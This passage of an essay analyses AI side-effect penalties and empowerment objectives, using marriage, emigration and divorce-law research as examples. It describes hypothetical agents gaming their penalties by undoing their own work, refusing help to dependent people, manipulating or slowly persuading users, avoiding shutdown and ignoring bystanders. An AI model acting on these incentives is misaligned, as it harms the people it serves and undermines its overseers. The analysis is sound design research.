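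Krakovna and colleagues proved that this works in deterministic worlds, but chance makes it harder. In one of their examples, a person who comes into a room knocks over a vase 10 per cent of the time. The agent should let the vase fall in those cases and leave it intact the other 90 per cent of the time. An average over the possibilities can't provide both incentives. The agent needs to know which case it is in, and the researchers could suggest only that a designer fix the simulation's random numbers, which nobody can do outside a simulation. An assistant faces the same difficulty with a couple who might or might not have married without it, because the share of similar couples who marry doesn't settle what these two would have done.

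### Undoing its own work

The inaction baseline also has a fault, which Krakovna and colleagues showed with another conveyor belt, this one carrying a vase that breaks if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98. An agent with the inaction baseline and a discounted relative reachability penalty scored 0, because it took the vase off the belt, collected its points, and put the vase back on to break.

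If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so the agent loses points at every step while the vase is intact. It can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt to break, which researchers call offsetting. The undiscounted, truncated version of relative reachability avoided this because it doesn't penalize reversible changes, and taking a vase off a belt is reversible. All the penalties did well with the starting-state baseline, since the vase was intact at the start.

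An assistant could do the same to the emigrant. Suppose she would have missed the deadline for her new visa, but the assistant finds a missing document and files it in time. She now has a visa that she wouldn't have had if the assistant had done nothing. If the assistant has already collected its reward for filing, it can reduce its penalty by getting the visa cancelled.

The stepwise baseline prevents this because it is updated at each step. Once the vase is off the belt, it would stay intact if the agent did nothing further, so the agent gains nothing by breaking it.

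But some actions take time to do damage. When an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is already part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues addressed this with inaction rollouts, which simulate a future in which the agent does nothing more. One rollout starts from the situation after the agent's action, and the other from the situation that would have resulted if it had not acted. The penalty compares the two at every future step and weights the comparison k steps ahead by (1 − γ)γᵏ. The weights sum to 1, and nearer differences count for more.

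Rollouts can misjudge a plan with several steps. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent may jump with a plan for landing, but the rollout leaves that plan out. An assistant that gives notice on the emigrant's flat, intending to book a new one the next day, would have to evaluate the notice as if it would never book one.

Rollouts can also remove an agent's incentive to prevent damage from its own earlier action. In the 2020 paper, an agent leaves a house to go to a shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The stepwise penalty penalizes the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door. After that, the default outcome is an open door and a broken vase, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. Krakovna and colleagues therefore returned to the original inaction baseline, which rewards closing it. To keep the agent from also undoing its task, they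 suggested giving the reward in every state where the task is complete, so that an agent that breaks the rescued vase loses the reward.

Lindner and colleagues objected that a reward large enough to prevent the undoing may also be large enough to make the agent ignore harm that follows from the task. Many tasks also have no clear finishing point, and an agent that keeps earning rewards after finishing has a reason to avoid being switched off. Krakovna had doubts about the original baseline, an imagined world where the agent never did anything. She said on AXRP that this world becomes less relevant the longer the agent works, and she thought there might be no good answer.

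Designers still choose different baselines. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, a 2025 paper, describes a method that keeps the stepwise baseline because that baseline doesn't penalize inaction or penalize the same action repeatedly.

### The price of helping

The AI receives no penalty for standing by under either inaction baseline, but it does for helping. Applying the formula for stepwise relative reachability to the marriage model shows that this penalty depends on what the person could have done alone. Krakovna and colleagues published the formula, but the figures below are a new calculation.

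Suppose a couple ask an assistant to file their marriage papers. The penalty uses undiscounted reachability, and the discount factor for the rollouts is 0.9. As before, only the loss of the never-married state counts.

If the couple could never marry without the assistant, they stay unmarried throughout the rollout in which it does nothing. The full weight of 1 falls on the loss of the never-married state, and dividing by the three states gives a penalty of 1/3. If they would have married one step later anyway, the two rollouts differ only at the first moment, which has a weight of 1 − 0.9, or 0.1. The penalty is 0.1/3, or about 0.033. For a couple who would have managed it n steps later, it is

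(1 − 0.9ⁿ)/3

| When the couple would have married without the AI | Penalty for filing the papers |
|---|---|
| 1 step later | 0.033 |
| 5 steps later | 0.137 |
| 10 steps later | 0.217 |
| 20 steps later | 0.293 |
| Never | 0.333 |

The AI's penalty for helping a couple who cannot marry without it is ten times its penalty for helping a couple who hardly need help. If the AI earns 1 point for helping and β is 4, it will file the papers for anyone who would have managed alone within thirteen steps, and refuse everyone else. The original inaction baseline, used without rollouts, also penalizes the AI more for helping the couple who need it more. The AI loses β/3 once if the couple would have married a step later anyway, but loses it at every step if they never would have.

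The penalty is therefore largest when the AI helps the people who depend on it most. It is small if the assistant helps an emigrant who writes the local language well and could post the letters herself tomorrow. The same help incurs a far larger penalty if she is too ill to leave the house or can't read the form that surrenders her permit.

The AI does make a bigger difference to the second woman's life, and a defender of the measure can say that the baseline is there because designers wanted the AI to be careful where it makes a big difference. That would be a good answer if the difference were harmful, but the formula has no term for whether the people involved authorised the change. The penalty would also be 1/3 if the assistant had forged the signatures of two people who didn't want to marry. Lindner and colleagues make a similar complaint about welcome side effects. If an AI running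 a chemical plant found a way to capture carbon dioxide at no cost, an impact penalty would discourage it.

A designer could lower β for people who need more help, but the assistant would then have less reason to avoid harming them, and these people may be the least able to notice a mistake.

### Persuading someone to marry

So far the couple have made up their own minds. An assistant can also influence what people decide, and then it is harder to tell whether the wedding is the couple's act or the assistant's.

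Suppose a man has no plans to marry, but something an assistant does leads him to propose. He makes the proposal himself, and he and his partner sign the register without the assistant's help. The assistant might have argued for marriage over several weeks, mentioned once that a friend had just got engaged, or only recommended the restaurant where he met his partner. In each case, the wedding wouldn't have happened if the assistant had done nothing.

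Alexander Turner, who developed attainable utility preservation, described a trade-off. If an AI is held responsible for all the effects of its actions, including what people choose to do in response, it has a reason to restrain them. He called this clinginess. If the designer instead exempts people's choices, the AI can avoid the penalty by getting them to act for it, which he called scapegoating. He proposed simulating the AI doing nothing on a given step while people still behave as though it had acted. Their decisions then appear both in this simulation and in the one where the AI acts, so they cancel out. This removed the clinginess, but an AI that could manipulate or threaten people would escape the penalty.

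The emigrant's assistant could go wrong whether or not its penalty counts her reactions to what it does. Suppose it includes a job abroad in her morning news summary, and she decides to apply. If her reactions count and the assistant foresees this one, it has a reason to leave the job out of the summary. If her reactions count but it didn't foresee this one, and its baseline is the world where it never acted, it now has a reason to hide the application form. If her reactions don't count, it could persuade her to surrender the permit herself without incurring a penalty for the loss.

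One reply is that holding an AI answerable for people's reactions needn't lead it to restrain them. Restraining someone is itself a large effect, so the AI might only learn from the penalty not to influence people unduly. That may be true of locking a person in a house, but it is less convincing for leaving a line out of a news summary, which changes very little except what the person knows.

Rollouts don't resolve the trade-off, and they introduce a bias toward slow persuasion. Suppose they include people's reactions, and an assistant persuades someone to marry who otherwise never would. If the wedding follows n steps after the persuasion, the same formula gives a penalty of 0.9ⁿ/3. That is 0.3 if the person marries on the next step, but about 0.04 if it takes twenty. The penalty for the slower persuasion is less than an eighth of the penalty for openly filing the papers of a couple who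 asked for help and couldn't marry without it. A discount factor closer to 1 would shrink the gap but not close it.

### Influence and manipulation

A designer might want to hold the AI answerable for manipulation but not for honest advice. Turner doubted that anyone could tell the two apart without judging which kinds of influence are acceptable. One AI might threaten a man until he proposes, while another answers his questions about marriage and he then proposes. A causal model can record that in both cases he would not have proposed without the AI's words. Calling the threats manipulation adds the claim that they bypassed or abused his judgement.

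Later definitions support Turner's view. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats manipulation as persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and human autonomy, while rational persuasion has transparent goals and appeals to reasons and evidence. These distinctions are sensible, but all of them involve values. Someone has to decide how much an assistant must disclose to count as transparent, and whether reminding a man of his age while he thinks about marriage counts as offering evidence or applying pressure.

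An AI's words alone may not be enough to tell whether a choice is the person's own or the AI's. In an example from *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), an AI agent nudges someone to stand up. The nudge may serve the person's interests if the agent is responding to vital signs that suggest a health risk, but it may be exploitative if its main purpose is to satisfy an insurer's rules. Similarly, an assistant could recommend marriage because of what a man has told it he wants or because of a contract with a wedding company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that researchers still disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

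### Sharing out responsibility

Turner guessed that a better solution might use something like the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the people who produced it. Each person's share is the average amount they add when they join, calculated over every order in which the participants could have joined.

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) uses counterfactual reasoning to divide responsibility for accidents. In one example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and crash because neither brakes. If they had braked, the first would have had an 80 per cent chance of stopping and the second 40 per cent. The method assigns 0.64 of the responsibility to the first car and 0.24 to the second, because the first was better able to prevent the crash. The remaining 0.12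 is the chance that they would have crashed even if both had braked.

One can apply the method to the wedding by treating the couple as one participant and the assistant as the other. If the couple can marry without help, their share is 1 and the assistant's is 0. If they need the assistant, the couple and the assistant each get 1/2, since either could have prevented the wedding by refusing. This is less severe than the penalty, which counts the whole loss against the assistant, but it still assigns the assistant more responsibility for helping people who need its help. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) raises a similar worry about the Shapley value: participants who contribute more to a task may get more of the blame.

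The shares also depend on whether the designer considers the wedding bad, a judgement the designer must make before applying the method. Mu and Najib assume that the outcome is undesirable, so they calculate what one participant adds by supposing that the others are trying to prevent it. They mention that for a desirable outcome one could instead suppose that the others are trying to bring it about. With that change, the assistant's share of the wedding and the couple's share both fall from 1/2 to 0, even though the papers and signatures are the same.

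A second approach divides an action's effect according to how it comes about. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, separated the effect through later decisions from the effect through the physical world. In their simulated hospital, an AI recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis, and a clinician can override it. In one failed case, a different choice by the clinician at step 10 would have given an 82 per cent chance of success. About 46 per cent of that effect came from how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and about 54 per cent from the change in the patient's condition.

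A designer could use such a split to penalize an assistant only for effects that don't pass through the person's own decisions. The penalty would then cover filing the papers but not giving advice. But persuasion works entirely through the person's decisions, so the assistant could still avoid the penalty by persuading the person to act, which is scapegoating again. The method may also give too little weight to the decisions of someone who trusts the AI. In the hospital simulation, it assigned less of the effect to the clinician's later decisions as the clinician's trust in the AI rose, and none when the clinician never overrode a recommendation. By this method, if someone follows all of an assistant's advice about their life, none of the later effect runs through them, even if they thought hard about the advice each time.

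### Removing the reason to persuade

Designers can avoid some of these difficulties by changing what the AI is rewarded for. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a method in which the designer marks parts of the world as delicate, meaning that it is hard to specify a reward for them and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing them. The paper's main examples are people's preferences and political beliefs. The designer calculates the AI's training score as if the delicate part had developed the way it would have under some default action, so the score leaves out whatever the AI achieves by changing that part.

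If the designer marks the wish to marry as delicate, an assistant that earns points for weddings gains nothing by persuading people to want one, because the designer calculates its score as if they wanted what they would have wanted anyway. An irreversibility penalty normally gives an assistant a reason to talk couples out of marrying. Calculating the penalty in the same way could remove that reason, because changing the couple's minds would not reduce the penalty.

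This has the great advantage of not requiring the AI to recognise manipulation, but it removes only the incentive to manipulate. The assistant may still change people's minds as a side effect, and Farquhar and colleagues consider that safe only if undirected influence is unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable in this sense, because most people can think critically when influences pull them in many directions. A person who consults one assistant every day about whether to marry may not have that protection.

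Someone also has to choose what counts as delicate, and a broad choice can remove the assistant's incentive to give useful warnings. Before the emigrant surrenders her permit, a good assistant would tell her that she may never get it back. The warning can help her only by affecting what she decides, so if the designer has marked her decision as delicate, the assistant gains nothing by giving it.

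## What an AI rewarded for keeping people's options open does with their commitments

The penalties described so far measure what the AI itself can reach, and they don't reward it for helping anyone. An empowerment objective instead rewards the AI for how many outcomes or goals people can reach, so the AI can increase its reward both by giving them new options and by leaving their existing ones intact.

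The original measure, empowerment, comes from information theory. In 2005, Alexander Klyubin and two colleagues treated the world as a channel that carries information from a person's actions to the state that follows. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel, the most information that her next few actions could carry about the resulting state. If the result of every action is certain, empowerment equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states she could reach, so eight reachable states give 3 bits.

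*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that operates four doors around a person. A robot that tries to guess her destination may open door B when she wants door C. A robot that maximizes her empowerment opens both. It gains nothing by opening door A, which is too small for her, or door D, which leads to the same place as C.

### Helping without knowing the goal

An AI rewarded for keeping a person's options open appeals to designers because it doesn't need to know what the person wants. Du and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid where heavy blocks surrounded a person and only the robot could move them. The robot rewarded for keeping her options open got her to her goal in all 100 trials, in 4.8 steps on average. A robot that inferred her goal from her movements was just as successful and faster, at 2.57 steps, when it considered only two goals and one of them was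 right. When neither was right, it succeeded in 55 trials, and when it treated every square as a possible goal, it succeeded in 50. It typically failed by putting a block on her goal. She then waited beside the block, so the robot learned nothing more about where she wanted to go.

Empowerment therefore looks like a good objective when an AI doesn't know what someone wants, but a slow way to help when it does. The emigrant has told her assistant exactly what she wants, so her case is closer to the second.

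Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to a programming assistant. They reasoned that someone typing predictable code has little influence on the result, so the assistant should write the predictable part and stop at the next real decision. In training, a language model estimated how predictable each stretch of existing code was, and the assistant learned to produce the longest stretch that was predictable enough. In a study with 18 programmers, 78 per cent said they would rather use this assistant than an ordinary one with a cap on the length of its suggestions. It made fewer suggestions (about 208 per person, against 333), and people accepted a larger share of them (8.1 per cent, against 6.2).

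The emigrant needs an assistant that stops at decisions, but predictability is a poor way to find decisions on a legal form. Once she has filled in the form that surrenders her permit, her signature is the most predictable thing on it and also the step she can't take back. Ellis and colleagues expect later assistants to act automatically whenever the user would predictably take an action, but their experiments used only competitive programming problems, where a user can delete a bad line.

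### Counting goals

Channel capacity measures how much a person can influence the world, whether or not she would ever want any of the results. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, replace it with a measure of the goals she can attain. A goal is a set of states that she might want the world to be in. For each possible goal, the AI calculates her goal-attainment capability, C:

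C = 1 if she has already attained the goal

C = γ × (expected C one step later) if she hasn't

As before, γ is the discount factor, and C is 0 for a goal she can no longer attain. The expectation comes from a model of how she would behave if she had that goal, including the mistakes she would make. The AI then adds up her capabilities over all the goals:

power = log₂ Σ C²

The exponent has to be greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham argue for 2. If she can choose among four goals and is certain to attain whichever she picks, her power is 2 bits. With two such goals it is 1 bit, and with one it is 0. Squaring the probabilities favors goals she can reliably attain. If she has only an even chance of attaining each of four goals, the sum is 4 × ¼, or 1, and her power is the base-2 logarithm of that, 0 bits.

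Because the measure allows for mistakes, more options aren't always better. Suppose someone picks the option she meant 88 per cent of the time when there are two, and less often as the list grows. The formula for the best menu length gives her about six options, whereas an AI that maximized channel capacity would keep adding more.

The method has worked in at least one small test. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), which presents an earlier version of the theory, describes a simulated robot that shared a grid with a person behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without any information about where the person wanted to go.

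### Why the AI asks, and why it obeys

The same measure gives an AI a reason to ask for confirmation. In the model that Heitzig and Potham analyse, a person wants the AI to do either A or B, and the AI doesn't know which. She gives an order, and the AI then asks her to confirm it a fixed number of times. At each step she gives the wrong answer by mistake with probability ε. If her answers conflict, the two of them start again, and if they all agree, the AI acts. With k as the number of answers, including the order itself, her capability for whichever goal she has is

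C = γᵏ(1 − ε)ᵏ / (1 − γᵏ(1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ − εᵏ))

The top line is the chance that she gets every answer right the first time, discounted for the k steps it takes. The bottom line allows for the rounds she has to repeat because her answers conflict.

With γ at 0.99 and an error rate of 10 per cent, C is 0.891 if the AI acts on the order alone, 0.964 if it asks for one confirmation, and 0.958 if it asks for two. The AI therefore asks her to confirm the order once, and then obeys. (According to the 2025 version, it would ask for two confirmations, but the formula gives one.) A single confirmation cuts the chance of the wrong action from 10 per cent to about 1.2 per cent. A second would remove most of the remaining risk, but the extra delay would lower C by more than the added accuracy would raise it.

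This result depends entirely on the possibility of mistakes. If the error rate is 0, the formula reduces to γᵏ, which is highest when the AI acts at once. The calculation also leaves out her power at any later time, so whether the action is reversible doesn't affect the result.

Heitzig and Potham give a separate reason why the AI would delay an irreversible action. While A and B are both still possible, the person has close to 1 bit of power. Once the AI has irreversibly done A, B is no longer possible and she has 0 bits. If the AI counts her power at every step, each step of delay adds almost another bit to its score.

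They argue that such an AI will eventually obey instead of asking forever, because she had the power to attain the goal before giving the order only if the AI was going to carry it out. This reasoning works if the AI settles its policy beforehand, as it does in the model, where it binds itself to act after k matching answers. An AI that decided afresh after her last answer would have a reason to ask again, because acting would earn it 0 bits and asking again nearly 1 bit.

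### The means to harm oneself

Heitzig and Potham also consider an AI that could give someone the means to harm themselves. Having the means increases the person's power by giving them another option, but using them may destroy much of that power later. Heitzig and Potham expect an AI that cares about later power to weigh these effects and provide the means only if it believes the person will most probably not use them for harm. The 2025 version adds that the AI must also consider the person sufficiently rational. No formal analysis supports these predictions about the AI's behaviour.

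A careful friend would act in roughly this way with a rope or a bottle of pills. But the formula includes only the power gained by having an option and the power lost by using it, not harm. Lasting commitments have the same pattern of gain and loss.

Heitzig and Potham's measure is easy to apply to the three-state model used earlier, although they don't discuss marriage. In this application, the possible goals are the three states themselves, and there is no discounting.

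| Situation | Never married | Married | Divorced | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could marry, but hasn't | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.58 bits |
| Married | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 bit |
| Unable to marry | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |

An AI that makes marriage possible for someone raises their power from 0 to 1.58 bits. Marrying then lowers it to 1 bit, so the AI has a strong reason to offer the choice but also a reason to prefer that nobody takes it. Its score is highest when a couple can always marry but never do, so it would give marriage licences most readily to people it expected not to use them, as with the pills. In the two-state model of parenthood, having a child lowers a person's power from 1 bit to 0.

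As with the earlier penalties, the cause is that an irreversible step leads only to states that were already within reach. Empowerment objectives improve on the penalties in one way, because an AI that refused to help anyone marry would lose the 1.58 bits, but they still give the AI an incentive to delay the wedding.

### What a defender could reply

A person who has married gets full credit for the goal of being married, while someone who could marry next year gets discounted credit. With γ at 0.9, the wedding raises C² for being married from 0.81 to 1, and C² for being divorced from about 0.66 to 0.81. These gains total about 0.34, but C² for never having married falls from 1 to 0, so power drops from 1.30 bits to 0.86. The gains reflect only the shorter wait to reach each goal, which is a small part of what most couples would say they had gained by marrying.

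This credit matters more when the chance is about to disappear. Without discounting, a couple facing their last opportunity to marry will have 1 bit of power if they do and 0 if they don't, so the AI will help them marry. Strangely, marriage gives them more power because they can still divorce, whereas if they miss this chance they can only stay single. If the law didn't allow divorce, both outcomes would be worth 0 bits and the AI would be indifferent.

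The appendix to the 2026 paper describes a version in which each goal is a possible course of events from now on. In this version, waiting also rules out options, because a year spent single excludes every course in which the person married that year. Suppose that each year a single person can marry or not, a married person can divorce or not, and a divorced person can remarry or not. Over five years, marrying in the first year leaves 16 possible courses (4 bits) for the other four years. Staying single in the first year leaves the same number, so the AI has no reason to prefer delay.

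This improvement depends on the couple being free to leave. If they marry under a law or vow that rules out divorce, they have one course left, which scores 0 bits. A person who stays single for the first year still has five, which score 2.3 bits: marrying in any of the four remaining years, or never. A marriage therefore scores lower the more binding it is. Parenthood gets the same result unless the designer describes parents' lives in more detail.

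Heitzig and Potham suggest that the AI could learn about someone's actual goals and replace the plain sum with an average weighted by how likely each goal is. Suppose the AI assigns a 90 per cent probability to being married as the goal, and splits the rest evenly between the other two states. With γ at 0.9, the weighted average of C² rises from 0.81 before the wedding to 0.94 after it, so the AI gains from the wedding itself. The same is true whenever the probability is above about 69 per cent. Weighting the earlier penalties couldn't make the AI gain from the wedding.

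The drawback is that the AI again has to find out what people want, which the approach was meant to avoid. The AI also scores higher if people come to want whatever they already have. A single man who no longer wants to marry gets the full score for being single, so an AI that could influence his wishes might find it easier to talk him out of marriage than to help him find a partner.

**Promises give other people something to rely on.** Heitzig and Potham prove that an AI that can bind itself will generally do so, because people who know how it will behave can plan better and achieve more of their goals. Their proof concerns one perfectly rational person and an AI, but a defender could extend the reasoning to two people who bind themselves to each other.

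In this example, each partner has four possible projects. They can carry out two of them alone. The other two, such as raising a child together or supporting each other through a change of career, succeed only if the other partner stays. Without a promise, each partner stays with a probability of 50 per cent. A promise raises that to 90 per cent, but the person who makes it gives up one solo project. The combined score below uses the 2026 paper's formula for adding up power across people. With the inequality-aversion parameter set to 1, as in the 2025 version, the formula is −log₂ Σ 2^(−power), which gives the most weight to the person with the least power.

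| Arrangement | Power of each partner | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither promises | 1.32 and 1.32 | 0.32 |
| Both promise | 1.39 and 1.39 | 0.39 |
| Only one promises | 1.86 (free) and 0.58 (bound) | 0.08 |

Here the AI favours the mutual promise without any change to the formula and without being told what the couple want. This reply accounts for something the other three leave out, which is that people often bind themselves so that someone else can count on them. The AI still gives no credit for being bound as such, only for the projects that the promise makes more reliable. The result also depends on how much more reliable real marriages make people. If the promise raised the chance of staying to less than about 87 per cent, both partners would have less power than before.

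### An assistant that works for one of them

The last row of the table is the best outcome for the partner who stays free, and an assistant rewarded only for that partner's power would aim for it. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies assistants of this kind in small simulated grids shared by a user and a bystander. In 27 to 56 per cent of layouts, depending on what the assistant could do, maximizing the user's empowerment left the bystander with less empowerment than an assistant acting at random did. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant could have freed them by moving a box but never did, because this brought the user no benefit.

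Assistants that inferred the user's goal did more damage, disempowering the bystander in 49 to 96 per cent of layouts. The rate was highest when the assistant could freeze the bystander in place. So an AI that learns what one spouse wants, as the reply about weights proposes, may treat the other spouse as an obstacle.

Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. This joint version increased the bystander's power in 52 per cent of the 106 layouts where the one-sided assistant had reduced it, and made no significant difference in the rest. The user collected less reward as a result. That may be the right tradeoff for a married couple, but someone has to decide how much weight to give each spouse, and the researchers point out that no correct set of weights exists.

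### When the AI is unsure what someone wants

Rewarding an AI for keeping a person's options open makes most sense when the AI knows very little about her goals. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) proved in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* that maximizing a version of empowerment guarantees the person a minimum average reward. The two main assumptions are that her possible goals are spread evenly over all states and that she can reach every state from where she starts. A couple at the registry office have one particular goal, so we can infer little about their reward from an average over every conceivable goal. The second assumption fails for anyone who starts out married, since they can't reach the state of never having married.

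Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose that the less confident an AI is in its estimate of a person's preferences, the more it should favour actions that preserve or expand that person's capacity to shape their own future. They treat those preferences as changing over time, partly through dealing with the AI. An assistant that has discussed emigration with its user for months would probably be confident about what the user wants, so it would have little reason to favour keeping the user's options open.

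The rule depends on how confident the AI is about what a person wants, and the person may be much more certain. They may have been sure for a year, while the AI has seen only two emails. The AI can often resolve its uncertainty by asking them. Asking helps less when the uncertainty is about what they will want in the future, and Kanwal and Tran also apply the rule to preferences that are unstable over the relevant period. Marriage and parenthood change what many people want, so an AI that took this literally would lean towards keeping options open before almost every wedding and birth, however sure the people were.

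Two of the framework's other principles can favor commitments. One concerns whether the person would endorse how things went, given the preferences they end up with, and many married couples would. Under the other, an AI may help people use commitment mechanisms, which hold their everyday choices to the things they care about more deeply. The framework is a sketch and doesn't rank these principles. If a couple asked the assistant to help them draw up an agreement that made divorce harder, the principle about commitment mechanisms would support the request, but the rule about uncertain preferences would count against it.

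## What people gain by binding themselves: marriage

A couple who ask an assistant to help them make divorce harder want fewer options than the law gives them. An AI that penalizes every lost option would count this only as a loss, but people who defend marriage vows have offered at least three reasons to want it. The practical reason is that two people can safely build a life together only if each can rely on the other to stay. Some philosophers go further and say that the binding is part of what makes a marriage valuable, so making a vow that either spouse could freely cancel would be a different act. Psychologists have also found some evidence that people become more content with a choice when they can't take it back.

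These explanations support different rules for an AI. If couples mainly want to rely on each other, the AI should protect whatever makes people reliable, which may not be irreversibility. If people can be content with a choice only once it is final, an assistant that always keeps choices reversible could make its users less happy.

### Making it safe to invest in each other

Suppose Ana and Ben, a married couple, will each have 10 points over the next few years if they keep their present jobs. Ana could instead support Ben while he studies, which would cost her 4 points and raise his later income by 12. If he stays with her, they share the extra 12 equally, and if he leaves, he keeps it all. The points count only money, not love or company.

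| What happens | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Ben doesn't study | 10 | 10 |
| Ben studies and stays | 12 | 16 |
| Ben studies and leaves at no cost | 6 | 22 |
| Ben studies and leaves, at a cost to him of 7 | 6 | 15 |
| Ben studies and leaves, paying Ana 5 | 11 | 17 |

If Ben can leave without penalty, he gains 6 points by going, and Ana ends up worse off than if she had never helped. If she foresees this, she won't support him, and both of them stay at 10. Ben would have 16 if he could bind himself to stay, so being free to leave makes him 6 points worse off. He has a selfish reason to give up the option, because Ana will support him once he no longer has it.

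Ana can accept some risk that Ben will leave. If she puts the probability at p, her expected total from supporting him is 12 − 6p, which is more than the 10 she would get otherwise as long as p is below one third. A penalty of 7 for leaving would keep Ben, because he would end up with 15 if he left and 16 if he stayed. If he instead had to pay Ana 5 for leaving, he would still leave, but she would still do better by supporting him, because she would end up with 11.

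The economist Betsey Stevenson looked for this behaviour in real couples. Between 1967 and 1978, 29 US states began allowing unrestricted unilateral divorce, in which one spouse can end the marriage without the other's consent, proof of wrongdoing or a long separation. *The Impact of Divorce Laws on Marriage-Specific Capital* (Stevenson, 2006) uses the 1970 and 1980 censuses to compare newlyweds in states that changed their law between those dates with newlyweds in states that did not. Stevenson chose couples in their first two years of marriage because longer-married couples had made many of their decisions under the old law, and because easier divorce might have removed more of the unhappy couples from that group.

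Newlyweds in states with unilateral divorce were about 10 per cent less likely to have one spouse working while the other studied, the investment Ana was considering. They were 8 per cent more likely to both work full time, and the wife was 5 per cent more likely to have a job. With all the controls included, they were 8 per cent less likely to have a child in those two years, a drop of 2.4 percentage points. Unilateral divorce had no overall effect on whether they owned a home.

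These results fit the example well, but they have other possible explanations. Stevenson could not separate changes in how couples behaved from changes in who married, and she found that more newlyweds had conceived a child before the wedding, which suggests that the mix of couples had changed. Some couples may only have postponed having children or going back to school. A wife who keeps her job has not necessarily invested too little in her marriage, since she may prefer to work. Stevenson's later paper, *Divorce Law and Women's Labor Supply*, found that unmarried women also worked more after the reforms. Distrust of a current husband can't explain that increase, though some of these women may have been preparing for a marriage they couldn't count on.

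Later research found effects on other decisions. Reynoso's *The impact of divorce laws on the equilibrium in the marriage market* (2018) found that newlyweds became more alike after the reforms, as one might expect if people relied less on a spouse to make up for what they lacked. Blair's *Divorce and Property Division Laws Shape Human Capital Investment* found that both men and women were less likely to get a bachelor's degree in states with unilateral divorce, especially where the law required an even split of assets. This may be a drawback of the payment that protects Ana, because Ben has less reason to study if he expects to hand over part of what he gains.

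The reforms may have changed behaviour without causing many more divorces. Ana's decision depends on what Ben could do, so she might refuse to support him even if few husbands leave. Lee and Solon, in *The Fragility of Estimated Effects of Unilateral Divorce Laws on Divorce Rates*, found that estimates of the effect on divorce varied greatly with the statistical method, and concluded that the effect remains unclear. That is a reason for caution about the other estimates, most of which come from similar comparisons between states.

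### What easier exit did for safety

The penalty for leaving that makes Ben reliable could also trap Ana. Suppose he becomes violent, so that staying is worth only 2 points to her and leaving is worth 6 before the penalty. A 7-point penalty reduces the value of leaving to −1, so she stays. The older laws tried to deal with this by allowing divorce for wrongdoing, but a victim had to prove the abuse in court against the person she feared.

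Stevenson and Wolfers, in *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law*, studied what happened when leaving a marriage became easier. They compared 36 states and the District of Columbia, which introduced some form of unilateral divorce, with 14 states that either already had it or never adopted it. They used suicide records from 1964 to 1996 and household surveys on domestic violence from 1976 and 1985. After the reforms, suicide among women fell by 8 to 16 per cent and domestic violence by roughly 30 per cent, whether men or women committed it. The number of women murdered by their partners fell by 10 per cent, though it may already have been falling in the reforming states. Stevenson and Wolfers found no clear effect on suicide among men or on the number of men killed by their wives.

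The fall in violence was too large to come only from violent marriages ending, so violence must also have declined in marriages that continued. Stevenson and Wolfers attribute this to bargaining power. When a wife can credibly threaten to leave, her husband has a reason to treat her better. Being able to leave can therefore protect her even if she stays, just as Ben being able to leave can discourage Ana from investing even if he stays.

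The protective effect may not hold everywhere. Calabresi (2024), in *Don't Leave Me Alone*, studied the same kind of reform in Mexico and found that physical violence by partners rose by 7.2 per cent five to nine years afterwards, with no significant change earlier or later. The American evidence still weighs heavily against making it very hard for everyone to leave a marriage. Fewer spouses supporting each other through school is a real loss, but most people would accept it in return for a large fall in violence.

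The effect of a penalty for leaving depends on who bears it. A rule that Ben must pay Ana 5 points when he leaves with the income from his degree protects her investment and still lets her escape. A flat penalty on whichever spouse leaves protects her if Ben wants to leave but traps her if she does.

### Whether the binding is part of the good

The benefits described so far make the vow a tool, which a couple could do without if something else made them equally safe. Many people would say that this leaves out what they meant by marrying. Healey (2023), in *Breaking Up and the Value of Commitment*, gives perhaps the best argument for this view by comparing commitment with equality. A marriage in which one spouse is entitled to the final say on every major decision is unequal, because equality depends partly on what the spouses are entitled to do. Similarly, if two people could each cancel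 every duty to the other at will, their relationship would lack the value of commitment, even if neither ever considered doing so.

In *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* (2013), the philosopher Ruth Chang tries to explain what a person does by committing. In one example, Harry is in hospital with a full bedpan and no nurse in sight. Emptying it is the nurses' job if you have only a casual relationship with him, but if you have committed yourself to him, his discomfort may give you a special reason to do it yourself. Chang asks how a commitment could create such a reason.

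Chang concludes that committing to someone is an act of will that makes their interests into reasons for oneself, much as one can give a new word a meaning by stipulating it. An intention doesn't seem to be enough, because planning to donate a kidney doesn't give anyone a good reason to donate it. A policy of treating Harry's needs as reasons doesn't work either. If they aren't reasons, a person following the policy is only pretending they are, and if they already are, the policy can't be what made them so. Unlike a promise, a commitment doesn't require the other person to know about it.

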